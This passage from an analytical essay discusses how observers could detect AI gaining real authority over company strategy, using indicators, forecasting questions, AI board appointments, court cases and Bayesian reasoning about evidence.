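American standards require auditors to examine the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. A rule that let auditors accept software's approval of such a transaction, with no person responsible for it, would count as a shift. Standard-setters usually publish drafts for comment, so observers would have some warning.

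The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly estimates of managers' employment and pay, with separate figures for chief executives. Each estimate draws on three years of survey responses, so a sudden fall would appear slowly. The figures also combine companies that use AI heavily with those that don't. A fall in the number of middle managers alone might mean only that workers bring them fewer problems. The number of managers could even rise during a shift into strategy. Chan and colleagues expect something similar in AI research, where people may become more valuable until AI can do the last tasks that depend on them.

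### Early and late signs

The next table separates signs of ability from signs of formal and real authority, and gives the data that observers can already follow.

| Indicator | Timing | What it bears on | Existing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations | Early | Ability | Benchmarks, mostly without executives |
| Forecasts of actions | Early | Ability | No regular series known |
| Profitable firm | Late | Ability | Owners' reports, rarely audited |
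| Spending limits | Early | Formal authority | None known for companies |
| Irreversible decisions | Late | Formal and real authority | Anthropic's data on single actions |
| Overrides | Early | Real authority | Anthropic's data on programming |
| Research priorities | Early | Real authority | Companies' own statements |
| Company law | Late | Formal authority | Statutes and draft laws |
| Insurance and audit | Late | Formal authority | Policy wordings and auditing standards |
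| Managers' jobs | Late | Real authority, indirectly | Yearly official statistics |

Chan and colleagues warn that many measures of automation record what has already happened, so there may be little time left to act once they look worrying. If the retail chain let AI choose its foreign markets in 2027, its accounts might not show the results until 2030, and an effect on managers' jobs could take even longer to appear. Early signs cause more false alarms. For example, a model may beat executives in a simulation without any board giving it a decision to make.

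### Forecasts about AI chief executives

Metaculus has an open question, *When will the first company...* (will_aldred, 2024), on when an AI chief executive will openly run a company above a certain market value. Around September 2025, the median forecast was August 2050 for a company worth $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth $1 trillion, but only 18 people had made a forecast. Manifold, another forecasting site, seems to have no similar question.

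The dates are little better than guesses. An earlier Metaculus forecast for one of the company sizes gave a 50% chance that the event would happen between 2034 and 2091 and a 21% chance that it would happen after 2100. It also gave a 7% chance of it happening before 2025, although the question had opened only in March 2024.

On a related Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, 96 forecasters put the chance of a public commitment to specific limits at 10%. The question doesn't cover who runs companies, but such limits could slow delegation to AI.

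The word "openly" makes the question about AI chief executives a poor measure of real authority. A company whose human chief executive approved everything an AI system proposed wouldn't count, but a company might count if it gave the title to a system with no power. A better question, and one that would be answered decades sooner, is whether a listed company will report before 2030 that an AI agent committed more than $10 million without a person's approval.

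### Titles, surveys and demonstrations

A company can easily give software a title, whether or not anyone acts on its advice. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) reports that the Kazakh state fund presented its AI board member, SKAI, to the country's president at a technology forum. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. But *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that the financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

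SKAI also depends on people to take part, because they have to upload its documents, set up its participation and sign any absentee ballots for it (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*).

Owners may have other reasons to want an AI director. One chief executive told the head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, that he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI. He said he wanted to make them nervous, so he asked for a price at half what he paid them.

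AI can influence an important decision without having a formal role. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes an Australian case, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, in which two directors asked ChatGPT how to remove a third instead of taking legal advice. ChatGPT described him as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that wasn't in the company's constitution. The judge found that the directors had acted oppressively. In another Australian case, about the casino company Star Entertainment, the court accepted that directors use AI to read board papers but criticised a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on AI summaries without an agreed policy.

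Court records like these show what directors did in private, but they are a biased sample because people rarely sue over advice that worked. Neely also considers the evidence thin, since neither court held a board liable for using a summary tool.

Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* describes a Nasdaq study from May 2026 in which 10% of respondents said they used AI in board work and 8% said their board had an approved tool. The study also mentions estimates that about two thirds of directors use AI in their role. If those estimates are right, most use is unofficial, and figures for approved tools greatly understate how many directors use AI.

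A vendor also has a reason to choose questions that make its market look large. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, found that 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should stay with people. A director could say yes after one discussion that changed nothing. Birchall reports the figure, and so does *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026), an article on the World Economic Forum's website whose lead author works for Board Intelligence. Readers of both articles might mistake one vendor's finding for two independent ones.

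The organiser of a staged demonstration can choose an easy task, help when the system gets stuck and publicise only the successes. Suppose 20 owners each let an agent run a shop that has a 50% chance of making a profit in any quarter, whatever the agent does. If the quarters are independent, any given shop has a 6% chance of four profitable quarters in a row, but the chance that at least one of the 20 manages it is 72%. An announcement about that shop would therefore mean little unless the public also knew how the other 19 did.

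### How much one observation should count

An observation is stronger evidence of a shift the more likely it is with a shift than without one. Suppose an observer believes that AI has real authority over strategy at 20% of retail chains, or 200 out of 1,000. The observer then learns that one chain's directors approved most of the strategic proposals with planted faults in a test. Suppose this would happen at 60% of chains where AI has real authority and 15% of the others. The result would then occur at 120 chains where AI has real authority and 120 where it doesn't, so the probability that AI has real authority at this chain rises from 20% to 50%.

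Now suppose the observer learns only that the chain has announced an AI board member, and that 36% of chains with a shift would do this, compared with 30% of those without one. Then 72 chains with a shift and 240 without one would make the announcement, so the probability of a shift rises to just 23%.

The first observation is four times as likely if a shift has occurred as if it hasn't, and the second only 1.2 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by each ratio gives the same results as before, odds of 1 (50%) and 0.3 (23%). Eight independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 would be needed to outweigh one with a ratio of four, because 1.2⁸ is about 4.3. Announcements are rarely independent, since companies copy one another and buy from the same vendors. These percentages are invented, and in practice an observer would have to estimate them from companies where it was already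 known whether a shift had occurred.

### What would count against a shift

A good test can lower the estimated probability of a shift as well as raise it. Directors would catch most of the planted faults at 40% of chains with a shift and 85% of those without one, so if this chain's directors had done so, the observer should have lowered the estimate from 20% to about 11%. If the chain had not announced an AI board member, the estimate would have fallen only to 19%.

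Several other results would count against a shift:

- Agents beat executives in simulations with weekly results but lose their lead when the results arrive a year later. Skill at operations would then not carry over to slow decisions.
- AI forecasts of randomised actions are no better after several years than a simple rule, such as predicting the average effect of earlier changes.
- Companies randomly choose which of their managers' overrides take effect, and those that do lead to better results. People would then have a reason to keep their veto, at least for decisions common enough to test.
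- Companies that let agents commit large sums later withdraw the power because of poor results. A withdrawal after one scandal would be weaker evidence, since it might reflect bad publicity.
- AI takes over most operational decisions at many companies, but five years later its share of the strategic projects that boards adopt has not risen.

To establish the last result, companies would have to record who first proposed each project, starting before the change. Five years later, directors might not remember whether the idea of entering Portugal came from a colleague or from a list the software had drawn up.
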